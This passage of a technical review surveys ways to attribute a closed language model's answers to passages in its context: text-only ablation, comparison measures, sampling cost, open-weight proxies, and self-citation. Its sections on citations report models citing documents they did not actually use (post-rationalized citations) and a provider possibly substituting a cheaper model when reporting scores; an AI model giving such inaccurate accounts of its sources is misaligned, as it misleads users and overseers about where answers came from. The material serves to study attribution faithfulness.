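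Outsiders who want to know which passage mattered probably lose more from the lack of forced scoring than from the lack of gradients, because summed gradient norms did about as well as guessing in Wang and colleagues' tests.

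## Ablation when only the answer's text is visible

Someone who can only read a model's replies can still remove or alter one passage at a time and compare each new answer with the original. It is harder to judge whether two answers differ in substance and, if they do, whether the change to the passage or random variation caused the difference.

### Comparing two answers

The simplest way to compare two answers is to check whether they match exactly. This works for a year, a name or a multiple-choice letter, but it treats every rewording of a longer answer as a change. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which are different strings but give the same medical advice.

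Counting shared words tolerates rewording. PromptExp, the method by Dong and colleagues, has a version that gives a masked token the score

$$1 - \frac{|\text{old answer} \cap \text{new answer}|}{|\text{new answer}|}$$

where the bars count tokens. Because the formula divides by the length of the new answer, it can miss information that has disappeared. If "The bridge reopened in 2019" becomes "The bridge reopened", every word of the new answer also appears in the old one. The score is therefore 0, although the year has gone.

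An entailment model can detect the missing year if it checks the right direction. MExGen, a method by Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, includes a measure of whether the old answer implies the new one. Rezaee and colleagues measure whether the new answer implies the old one. The table shows what each comparison should give when the old answer is "The bridge reopened in 2019":

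| New answer | Exact match | Word-overlap score | Old implies new | New implies old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2019 the bridge reopened | No | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| The bridge reopened in 2018 | No | 0.2 | No | No |
| The bridge reopened | No | 0 | Yes | No |

Only the last column separates the harmless rewording from the two real changes, but Rezaee and colleagues' version of that measure can give a high score to an unrelated answer. Entailment models usually give probabilities for three outcomes: the first text implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Rezaee and colleagues drop the third outcome, called neutral, and rescale the other two. If the new answer is about something else entirely, the model might give 0.98 to neutral, 0.015 to implication and 0.005 to contradiction. The rescaled score would then be 0.75, which wrongly suggests that the old statement mostly survived.

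Embedding similarity handles rewording well but can miss small, decisive differences. Two sentences that differ only in a year share nearly all their words, so their embeddings might have a similarity of 0.97, while a harmless paraphrase scores 0.93. The paraphrase would then count as the bigger change. A diagram of MExGen shows how a score can also exaggerate a small loss. The model's original answer is that Beyoncé "was born and raised in Houston". When the words "and raised" are removed from the context, the answer is only that she was born there. The similarity score falls from 1.0 to 0.4, although the question was where she was born and the city is still right.

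A second language model can also act as a judge. If its prompt includes the question, it can take into account that the year matters and the phrasing doesn't. But it may overlook a changed detail in a long answer, or compare the new answer with what it learned in training instead of with the old answer. It also adds a model call for every comparison.

### Why one new answer is not enough

Suppose the model answers "2019" nine times in ten with the context unchanged. If we remove twenty irrelevant passages one at a time and generate one new answer for each, the chance that at least one passage falsely seems to matter is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. The original answer was also a random draw. If it happened to be "2018", nearly every removal would seem to change the answer, because most new runs would give "2019".

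A model rarely produces the same long answer twice, so the similarity between answers is usually below 1 even when the prompt is unchanged. If answers to the full prompt have an average similarity of 0.92 to each other, an average of 0.91 after removing some text is weak evidence that the text affected the answer. The comparison therefore needs repeated answers from both the full and the shortened context.

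Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, but answers from a commercial interface may still vary. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers process many users' requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on the number of requests. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. Dong and colleagues set the temperature to zero for GPT-3.5 and still averaged five runs of their experiment.

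A temperature of zero can also hide real effects. If removing a passage lowers the probability of "2019" from 0.90 to 0.55, "2019" is still the most probable answer, so the text stays the same.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Rauba and colleagues' method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), compares sets of answers instead of single ones. It scores each word of the prompt as follows:

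1. Collect repeated answers to the original prompt. The published code requests 40 by default, and the experiments used a temperature of 1.
2. Replace the word with a near neighbour and collect a second set. GPT-4 supplied the neighbours, such as "charged" for "accused".
3. Convert every answer to an embedding and compute the energy distance between the two sets.
4. Test whether that distance is larger than chance would produce.
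5. Repeat with other neighbours and average the results.

For original answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and new answers $y'_1, \dots, y'_m$, the energy distance in its standard form is

$$E = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\sum_{b=1}^{m} d(y_a, y'_b) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n} d(y_a, y_b) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{m} d(y'_a, y'_b)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two answers. The first term measures how far apart the two sets are, and the other two subtract the variation within each set. The paper's main text puts similarities where the distances should be, which reverses the sign, but its code uses the standard form.

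In the bridge example, let $d$ be 0 for two answers with the same year and 1 otherwise, and suppose that the model answers only "2019" or "2018". Removing passage A lowers the probability of "2019" from 0.90 to 0.15. An answer from before the removal and one from after it then differ with probability 0.78, two answers from before with probability 0.18, and two from after with probability 0.255. The energy distance is 2 × 0.78 − 0.18 − 0.255 = 1.125. Removing passage B lowers the probability only to 0.88, which gives an energy distance of 0.0008.

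DBSA's code uses cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity. With every embedding scaled to length one, the energy distance then simplifies to the squared Euclidean distance between the two average embeddings. Rauba and colleagues chose the energy distance partly because it can detect differences beyond the average, but this version can't detect them.

The significance test pools the 80 answers, then 500 times shuffles them, splits them into two groups of 40 and recomputes the distance. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the original. DBSA then averages the p-values over a word's neighbours, which can hide an effect. If one replacement changes the answer (p = 0.002) and two others have no effect (p = 0.5 each), the average is 0.33.

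Near-neighbour replacements show how sensitive the answer is to wording, not whether a passage supplied it. Replacing "reopened" with "resumed" in passage A would probably change nothing, even if the model took the year from that sentence. Rauba and colleagues say the framework works with any change to the prompt, so someone could keep the statistics but remove whole passages instead.

Nobody knows how sensitive the models really are to each word, so the evidence for DBSA consists of illustrative examples, one legal and one medical. Rauba and colleagues ran it on two closed models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on several open-weight ones. The word rankings for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correlated at only 0.14. Rauba and colleagues take such low correlations as evidence that the models respond to different words, but sampling noise would also lower the correlations.

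### The price of repetition

A standard formula estimates how many answers per condition are needed to distinguish two probabilities, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). If the model gives the same answer with probability 0.9 when a passage is present and 0.8 when it is absent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196 answers per condition. Twenty passages and the full context make 21 conditions, so the total is about 4,100 calls. Forced scoring needs 21 calls and has no sampling error.

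The cost depends heavily on the size of the effect. In the first row of the table, the number comes from an exact test, because the formula is unreliable for such small samples:

| Probability of the same answer | Answers per condition | Calls for 20 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.90 to 0.15 | 8 | 168 |
| Falls from 0.90 to 0.80 | 196 | 4,116 |
| Falls from 0.90 to 0.88 | about 3,800 | about 80,000 |

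Text-only ablation is therefore a practical way to find decisive passages, such as passage A, but not to measure slight influences, such as passage B's. With 40 answers per set, DBSA can reliably detect a fall in the probability of a particular answer from 0.90 to about 0.65, but not a much smaller fall. In its medical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a significant effect. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the model is stable, but the test could easily have missed moderate effects.

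The calculation also assumes that every answer is classified correctly. If a judging model misclassifies 5% of the answers in each direction, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80 are measured as 0.86 and 0.77, and the number of answers needed per condition rises from 196 to about 290. Testing twenty irrelevant passages at the 5% level produces one false alarm on average. Dividing the significance level by twenty prevents most false alarms, but it raises the number of answers needed per condition from 196 to about 370, even without classification errors.

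All twenty comparisons use the same full-context answers, so collecting more of those and fewer from each removal reduces the total number of calls. About 490 answers from the full context and 147 from each removal give the same power as 196 of each, with about 3,400 calls in total. A user could also start with eight answers per passage and make further calls only for passages that seem to matter.

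### Removing documents and sentences in retrieval systems

*RAG-Ex* (Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) applied regeneration to question answering in English and German. It splits the prompt into parts, changes one part at a time, generates a new answer and compares it with the old one. It works with both proprietary and open models. Its software, *explainable lms*, compares answers by embedding similarity, two kinds of edit distance or overlapping word sequences. A changed year in a long answer would be a small difference by all four measures.

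In the follow-up paper *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems*, Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues (2025) report that, of the methods they tried, removing one sentence at a time gave the most intuitive explanations. RAG-Ex's explanations matched the parts of the prompt that users marked as important with an F1 of 76.9%. Users rated the explanations 3.42 for completeness and 3.45 for correctness, compared with 3.98 and 4.04 for a method that uses the model's internals. These results measure plausibility.

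Another system, RAGE, removes or reorders retrieved documents and checks whether the answer changes, according to *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025). It looks for a counterfactual explanation, a minimal change that leads to a different answer. This can handle repeated facts, because the search can go on to remove every copy. However, there may be many subsets to test, since twenty passages have 1,350 subsets of one to three passages. Random variation is also a serious problem, because the search may stop at the first changed answer, and with one run per subset that change may be due to chance.

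A counterfactual explanation describes one change to the context. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) instead looks for if-then rules that hold across many combinations of documents, such as "if this document is present, the model recommends an outdated treatment." The search skips combinations that cannot produce a valid rule.

Balanos and colleagues' own system answers multiple-choice medical questions, so comparing answers only requires comparing letters. It retrieves chains of linked medical concepts and removes parts of them. One question asked for the term for a baby's underdeveloped lungs caused by missing kidneys and too little amniotic fluid. The model chose "an association". After the system removed one intermediate concept, the model chose "a sequence", the correct term. The removed concept had apparently contributed to the mistake, although a single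 new answer can't rule out chance.

*Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (Saha Roy, Foltyn and colleagues, 2024) presents RAGONITE, a system that answers questions about a company's internal web pages. RAGONITE first groups near-identical pieces of evidence, then removes one group at a time. After each removal, the closed model GPT-4o-mini writes several new answers, and the group's score is one minus their average embedding similarity to the original answer.

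Saha Roy and colleagues tested this on 364 English and German questions for which the retriever had found the right page. The highest-scoring evidence came from that page for 79.9% of questions, compared with 77.2% for a simpler method that measures the similarity between the evidence and the answer. The difference is about ten questions and comes entirely from the German ones. In English, the simpler method did better (80.7% against 78.6%). The test measures whether the evidence corroborates the answer, so it only weakly supports claims about what caused the answer.

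RAGONITE shows users percentages, and Saha Roy and colleagues noticed that these could be almost equal, for example 20% for the top group and about 16% for each of five others. The conversion from scores to percentages explains much of this. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With invented scores of 0.30 for the top group and 0.05 for the rest, the shares are 20% and 16%. Saha Roy and colleagues therefore divide the scores by 0.05 first, which in this example raises the top share to 97%, although the evidence is the same. As with other scores converted to shares, the percentages don't show the size of the effect.

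### Scoring words and phrases

Besides its log-probability measure, PromptExp has two that need only text: embedding similarity and word overlap. Dong and colleagues tested all three on the open-weight model Llama-2 and the closed GPT-3.5. In their test with positive and negative sentences, they replaced either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring words with random ones. The table shows how often the model's label changed:

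| Measure | Llama-2, highest | Llama-2, lowest | GPT-3.5, highest | GPT-3.5, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 68% | 29% | 70% | 8% |
| Log-probability | 60% | 37% | 63% | 9% |
| Word overlap | 53% | 38% | 55% | 5% |

All three found words that mattered more than the lowest-scoring ones, including on the closed model. The gap between the two text-only measures is puzzling. If every reply was a single label, each measure could give a masked word only two scores, one if the label changed and one if it didn't, so both should have ranked the words identically. The gap probably comes from longer replies, differences between runs or how the software broke ties.

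Such ties are common. Dong and colleagues note that the text-only measures often give a token a score of exactly zero, because removing it leaves the reply unchanged. This avoids the faint noise in many gradient maps, but the tokens that score zero can't be ranked against each other.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed MExGen for longer texts. Like AttriBoT's two-stage search, it first scores whole sentences, then scores phrases or words only within the highest-scoring sentences. At each stage, MExGen can use leave-one-out, a linear surrogate called C-LIME or a limited form of Shapley value called L-SHAP. C-LIME removes only a few units at a time and typically needs five to ten ablations per unit, so 50 sentences would require generating 250 to 500 new answers.

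MExGen offers five measures for turning text into numbers, including embedding similarity, entailment and BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the resulting scores with scores based on log-probabilities. For the small summarisation model DistilBART, the rank correlations were 0.43 to 0.58, with BERTScore and embedding similarity the highest. For the question-answering model Flan-T5-Large, they were 0.44 to 0.47. Text-only scores therefore contain some of the same information as probability-based ones but are far from interchangeable with them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities when available.

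They also tested how well MExGen's rankings identify influential text. They removed the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, which they accessed through an interface that returned only text. Higher is better, and PartitionSHAP is an existing method that groups neighbouring tokens:

| Task | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
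|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, XSUM | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| Summaries, CNN/Daily Mail | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Questions, SQuAD | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

Leave-one-out came within about two points of the best method on every task, so the more complicated methods may not be worth their extra calls when each call is expensive. All the methods in the table used the same measure for scoring and for the final test, which favours that measure but applies equally to all the methods. None of the models was closed, although two ran under the same text-only restriction.

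In a user study, 88 machine-learning practitioners compared explanations of DistilBART's summaries, and 57% found the BERTScore explanations more faithful, while 35% favored the log-probability explanations. Participants judged how convincing the explanations looked, so the study doesn't support Monteiro Paes and colleagues' inference that losing access to probabilities may sometimes do no harm. BERTScore may just highlight the phrases that people expect to matter.

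### Training a separate model to predict influence

Rezaee and colleagues published a method in August 2026 that needs no calls to the target model after training. They collect prompts and responses from the target model and use them to train an energy-based model. This model gives each pair a number, the energy, which should be low for sentences that belong together and high for mismatched ones. They then train a small network, the interpreter, to pick the prompt sentences most compatible with a chosen sentence of the response.

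Training the interpreter takes 20,000 calls. A text-only version of LIME, an older surrogate method, used 1,000 calls per prompt, so the interpreter saves calls after 20 prompts. Leave-one-out needs 16 calls for a prompt of 15 sentences with one answer per condition, so the interpreter would save calls only after 1,250 prompts. With ten answers per condition, leave-one-out needs 160 calls, which lowers that to 125 prompts.

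The only closed model in the tests was GPT-4o-mini, which answered questions on everyday topics, medicine and law. In 64% to 75% of cases, the prompt sentence that the interpreter ranked first was among those that another language model rated highest, which is a measure of plausibility too.

For faithfulness, Rezaee and colleagues used two open-weight models that wrote short biographies from lists of facts. They generated one text from only the selected facts and another from only the remaining facts. The score is how well the target sentence survived in the first text minus how well it survived in the second. The results for Llama 3.1 8B depend heavily on the comparison measure:

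| Measure | Interpreter | Text-only LIME | String matching | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.108 | 0.131 | 0.060 | −0.244 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.023 | 0.301 | 0.240 | −0.107 |
| Log-probability | 0.124 | 0.421 | 0.725 | −0.180 |

String matching looks for facts whose wording resembles the target sentence. The interpreter did better than string matching on entailment but much worse on the other two measures. Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the most reliable measure because the others reward copied wording. Their concern is reasonable, but their entailment score has the problem with neutral answers described earlier, so the interpreter's advantage over string matching is uncertain.

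The interpreter also never tests the answer it explains, and Rezaee and colleagues describe its results as observational rather than causal. For the bridge question, it would give passage A the same score whether the model took the year from that passage or from its training data, because the interpreter uses only the text of the prompt and the answer.

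## Open proxy models and the model's own citations

An open-weight language model can compute how probable an answer is, which Rezaee and colleagues' 181-million-parameter interpreter never does. Someone who has a closed model's answer can use a downloaded model as a proxy, giving it the question, the passages and that answer, and applying forced scoring. This makes leave-one-out, ContextCite and even gradients possible.

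The resulting scores describe the proxy, and they apply to the closed model only if removing a passage changes the answer's probability in roughly the same way in both models. Suppose the closed model learned the bridge's year in training, so that passage A's true score is only 0.02. A proxy that didn't learn the year might give passage A a score of 1.79. Both models answer "2019" when given the passages, but only the proxy depends on passage A. Small models generally retain fewer facts than large ones, so proxies probably overstate a passage's importance more often than they understate it.

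### Scoring an answer that another model wrote

Qi and colleagues warn in a footnote that forcing an open model to score another model's answer would probably make the attribution less valid, because the open model would not naturally have written that answer. Later in the paper, they call it promising to test whether MIRAGE stays accurate when a smaller model scores a larger model's answer. That test would check the prediction in their footnote.

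The warning matters most for MIRAGE's gradient step. Suppose the closed model wrote "2019", but the proxy misreads passage A and gives "2016" a higher probability. The gradient then shows which tokens would push the proxy towards "2019", an answer it would not have given. Leave-one-out can also fail here, because the proxy may give "2019" no higher probability with passage A than without it.

The most encouraging evidence comes from AttriBoT. Its 8-billion-parameter Llama proxy accounts for about 88% of the variation in the large Llama model's scores, and its 1-billion-parameter proxy for about 77% (the squares of the correlations that Liu, Kandpal and Raffel reported). But models in one family share a design, a training objective and much of their training text. Nobody outside the company that built a closed model knows how much of this the model shares with any proxy.

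Models with the same design can rank passages differently because of what they have learned. When Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on new facts, the passage rankings before and after fine-tuning agreed only slightly to moderately better than chance.

### Comparing open models with closed ones

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested proxies directly on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They removed each of the 27,516 sentences in the prompts, one at a time, and measured the change in the log-odds of "yes" against "no". This requires only the probabilities of two tokens, which some closed models return. To compare two models, they squared the correlation between the models' changes in log-odds.

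Between open and closed models, the median agreement was 0.40 and the highest was 0.56. Shuffling the scores gave 0.175, and repeated measurements suggested a ceiling of at least 0.91, so the proxies did better than chance but fell well short of the ceiling. With single words instead of sentences, the median over all pairs of models fell from 0.45 to 0.17.

These figures are far below AttriBoT's 0.88, but the change of developer may not be the main reason. Pairs of open models also had a median of 0.40, and two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached only 0.56. The type of question probably matters too. A short factual answer often depends on one or two sentences, whose large effects can dominate a correlation. A yes-or-no answer may depend on the passage as a whole.

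The models agreed better on answers (median 0.67 between open and closed models) than on the effects of sentences. Much of the agreement on answers was about whether the answer was yes or no. Among questions with the same correct answer, the medians over all pairs of models were similar for answers (0.50 and 0.41) and for sentence effects (0.43 in both groups). Agreement on answers is therefore a poor test of whether a proxy will correctly explain a closed model's answers.

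Someone looking for the decisive sentence may care more about whether the proxy ranks it first than about the correlation. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to explain GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one sentence gave the answer the strongest support, the proxy's top-ranked sentence was GPT-4o's most influential passage sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for counting shared words. In the other two-thirds, the proxy was right 47% of the time, which makes about 59% overall. The proxy's confidence in its own answer did not help identify the prompts where it was reliable.

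The pattern held for six targets that the researchers describe as closed. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite have withheld parameters, so the other three must be large Llama models that the researchers reached through a hosted service. They also left out Anthropic's Claude models, which return no log-probabilities, so a user can't run this test on the models that most need a proxy. A user can instead take a sample of answers, remove the passage that the proxy ranks highest for each, and check whether the closed model's answers change.

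### Small proxies for a closed agent

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) used gradients from small open models to explain actions by GPT-4.1. If an agent cancels a flight reservation, an auditor may want to know which policy allowed the cancellation or where the reservation number came from, and the answers lie in different parts of the record.

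The method gives the proxy a choice between the real action and an alternative without the part in question, such as proceeding without that reservation number. It takes the gradient of the difference between the two options' raw scores, averaged over two prompts with the option labels swapped. It then gives more weight to tokens whose embeddings resemble the auditor's question. To score a step in the record, it sums the step's token scores and divides by the square root of the number of tokens. In the earlier example of noisy token scores, where summing alone ranked the trout passage first, this would give the trout passage 0.14 and passage A 0.27.

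Three proxies, with 2 to 3 billion parameters apiece, each ranked the steps. If they disagreed about the top step, another small language model chose among their leading candidates. Over 1,041 test questions, this method found the right source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models that read the whole record, found it 60.4% of the time. With the Qwen proxy alone, however, leave-one-out ablation ranked the right source first for 45% of questions, compared with 38% for the new gradient-based method.

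A source counts as "right" here if GPT-5.6 proposed it as the visible basis of the action and human reviewers checked it. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues distinguish this from what caused the action inside the acting model. In a separate test on open-weight agents, some proxies were better at finding the labelled sources than the acting model was when it served as its own proxy. This is good evidence that small models can find relevant text, but it does not show whether GPT-4.1 relied on the same text.

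### Asking the model for its sources

A closed model can also cite its own sources. In prompted self-citation, the developer numbers the passages in the prompt and instructs the model to write a marker such as "[1]" after each statement it takes from one. This takes almost no extra computation and needs only the model's text output, but it depends on the model following the instruction. Qi and colleagues tested two models with 7 billion parameters, which left at least one sentence uncited in 95.7% and 99.3% of their answers. The models also used wrong formats and cited documents that did not exist. In one answer, Zephyr β explained that a library "desensitizes" a book on loan so that it won't set off the alarm, but did not cite the retrieved document that gave exactly this explanation.

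In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) train a model to cite better. They argue that a model treats "[2]" as a generic placeholder with no particular connection to the second document, so they replace the marker's embedding with the average of the embeddings of that document's tokens. During training, the model learns when to write a marker and then picks the document whose average best matches its internal state. This improved citation quality by an average of 5.8% over the best earlier method. They measured citation quality with an entailment model, so the gain is in how well the cited documents support the model's statements.

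Providers have also built citation into their products. Under Cohere's prompt template for Command R+, a model trained for retrieval, the model predicts which documents are relevant, predicts which ones to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes it again with them. In 2025, Anthropic's interface could return the exact text that Claude cited from a supplied document, and the search tools of OpenAI and Google could link parts of an answer to web pages. These citations make the cited text easy to find, but they don't measure how the answer would have differed without it.

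Other software adds citations after the model has written its answer. The frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex can do this by similarity, and an entailment model can look for a passage that implies each sentence. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, because the process that picks them is unconnected to the one that wrote the answer. Entailment also works less well when a statement depends on two passages, as in the comparison of Alice's and Charlie's heights, because neither passage implies the statement alone.

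### Correct citations of unused passages

Wallat and colleagues hold that a model that answers from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out. They tested Command R+ on questions from Natural Questions, with five retrieved documents for each question. As in Khan and Bhuyan's test, they copied a short cited phrase from the model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a different document and asked the question again. If the model then cited that document for the phrase, they counted the citation as post-rationalization, because a document shouldn't be cited merely for containing the phrase.

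The new answer repeated the phrase in 63% to 70% of cases. Among those, the model cited the altered document this often:

| Document that received the phrase | Cited for it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's abstract overstates this result by describing it as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. The figure measures how often the model cited documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, not how often ordinary citations name an unused passage. The researchers also don't report asking again with the documents unchanged, so some of the citations might have appeared anyway. Khan and Bhuyan's later version included a comparison without the copied words and found no such citations. The tendency to cite matching words therefore seems real,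 but these experiments don't establish how common it is in normal use.

### Inside one model's decision to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal values of Llama 3.1 8B as it decided whether to add a citation. Each question came with one document. It was either relevant, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", or a distractor, a sentence of the same form about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. At the end of the answer, the researchers subtracted the raw score of a full stop from that of the opening bracket that begins a citation.

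They then used activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run into the other. If $D$ is the difference in raw scores, a patch from the relevant run into the distractor run gets the score

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{distractor}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{distractor}}}$$

Suppose the bracket leads by 4 with the relevant document and trails by 2 with the distractor. A patch that gives it a lead of 1 restores half of the preference for citing, so it scores (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5.

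The strongest early effects involved the name that the document and the question share. Changing the internal values at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question's wording was the same in both runs. Many parts of the model then contributed, mainly in layers 10 to 20. Disrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring any single head typically brought back only 10% to 30%.

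The values at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss had expected them to be if the model cited the document because its answer came from there. They conclude that the citation may come from a shortcut, such as matching names, that runs alongside the process that produces the answer.

Part of this finding may come from the choice of distractors. Only the relevant documents mentioned Uganda, so matching the name was enough to tell them apart from the distractors. A distractor that mentions Uganda without giving its capital would be a harder test. The researchers also did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't show that the two processes are separate.

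Their interventions give stronger evidence. Multiplying the output of the parts that promote citing by 1.2 produced more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on answer correctness. Multiplying the output of the parts needed for citing by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. If a citation can appear or disappear while the answer stays equally accurate, its presence is weak evidence of where the answer came from. On HotpotQA, where the model had to cite exactly the right set of documents, multiplying by 1.2 raised the success rate only from 0.1% to 2.4% of 6,808 questions. All these results come from one small model, so larger models trained to cite may work differently.

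### Training with ablation scores

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried to bring a model's citations closer to its actual dependence on the text. Their method, *SelfCite* (2025), rewards a citation if the cited text is both necessary and sufficient for the response. Removing necessary text makes the response less probable, and keeping only sufficient text leaves it about as probable as before. For cited text $E$, adding the two measurements gives

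$$\big[\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus E, Q)\big] + \big[\log p(R \mid E, Q) - \log p(R \mid C, Q)\big]$$

The terms for the full context cancel, leaving $\log p(R \mid E, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus E, Q)$. The model can write several candidate citations and keep the one with the highest reward, or its developers can train it to prefer such citations. *SelfCite* reports F1 gains of up to 5.3 points on LongBench-Cite, a test of whether citations support the statements they accompany.

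Trinh and colleagues object that the reward inherits the weakness of ablation when the model already knows the fact. Invented numbers for the bridge show how:

| Cited text | Reward if the model doesn't know the year | Reward if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Passage A | ln(0.88 / 0.15) ≈ 1.77 | ln(0.95 / 0.93) ≈ 0.02 |
| Passage B | ln(0.06 / 0.88) ≈ −2.69 | ln(0.93 / 0.95) ≈ −0.02 |
| All three passages | ln(0.90 / 0.05) ≈ 2.89 | ln(0.95 / 0.93) ≈ 0.02 |

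When the model knows the year, passage A still scores higher than passage B, but its lead shrinks from 4.46 to 0.04, so a passage that slightly affected the wording could easily overtake it. The reward then barely distinguishes good citations from bad ones, though it doesn't discourage citing passage A. The last row shows that citing everything also scores at least as well as citing the right passage, so developers who use this reward need to limit the length of citations.

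The reward makes the model more likely to cite text that its response depends on. But after training, the model writes its citations without running any ablations, so each citation is a prediction of what an ablation would show.

### Scores from the provider

If a provider ran the ablations itself and returned the scores, users would have measurements from the model that wrote the answer, which no proxy can give them. The provider could also ablate text that users can't see or control, such as hidden instructions, passages from a hosted search and the model's reasoning. AttriBoT's approximations or AT2's use of attention weights could keep the computation manageable.

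Users would have to trust that the provider computed the scores on the same model and prompt that produced the answer. A smaller model from the same family would be cheaper to run, and users could not detect the substitution from the scores alone. A provider might also want its answers to look well grounded, or prefer not to show how heavily they rely on one publisher's articles. Users would also need to know the method and the total effect of the context to interpret the scores.

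Users can check some of this from outside. A user could add a passage with an invented fact, ask about it and see whether the passage gets a high score. Adding a second copy would help to show which method the provider uses, since each copy's score should drop to about zero under leave-one-out and to about half the original score under Shapley values. For ordinary answers, the user could remove the top-scoring passage and generate new answers, but this is practical only for large effects, so users would have to trust the small scores without checking them.
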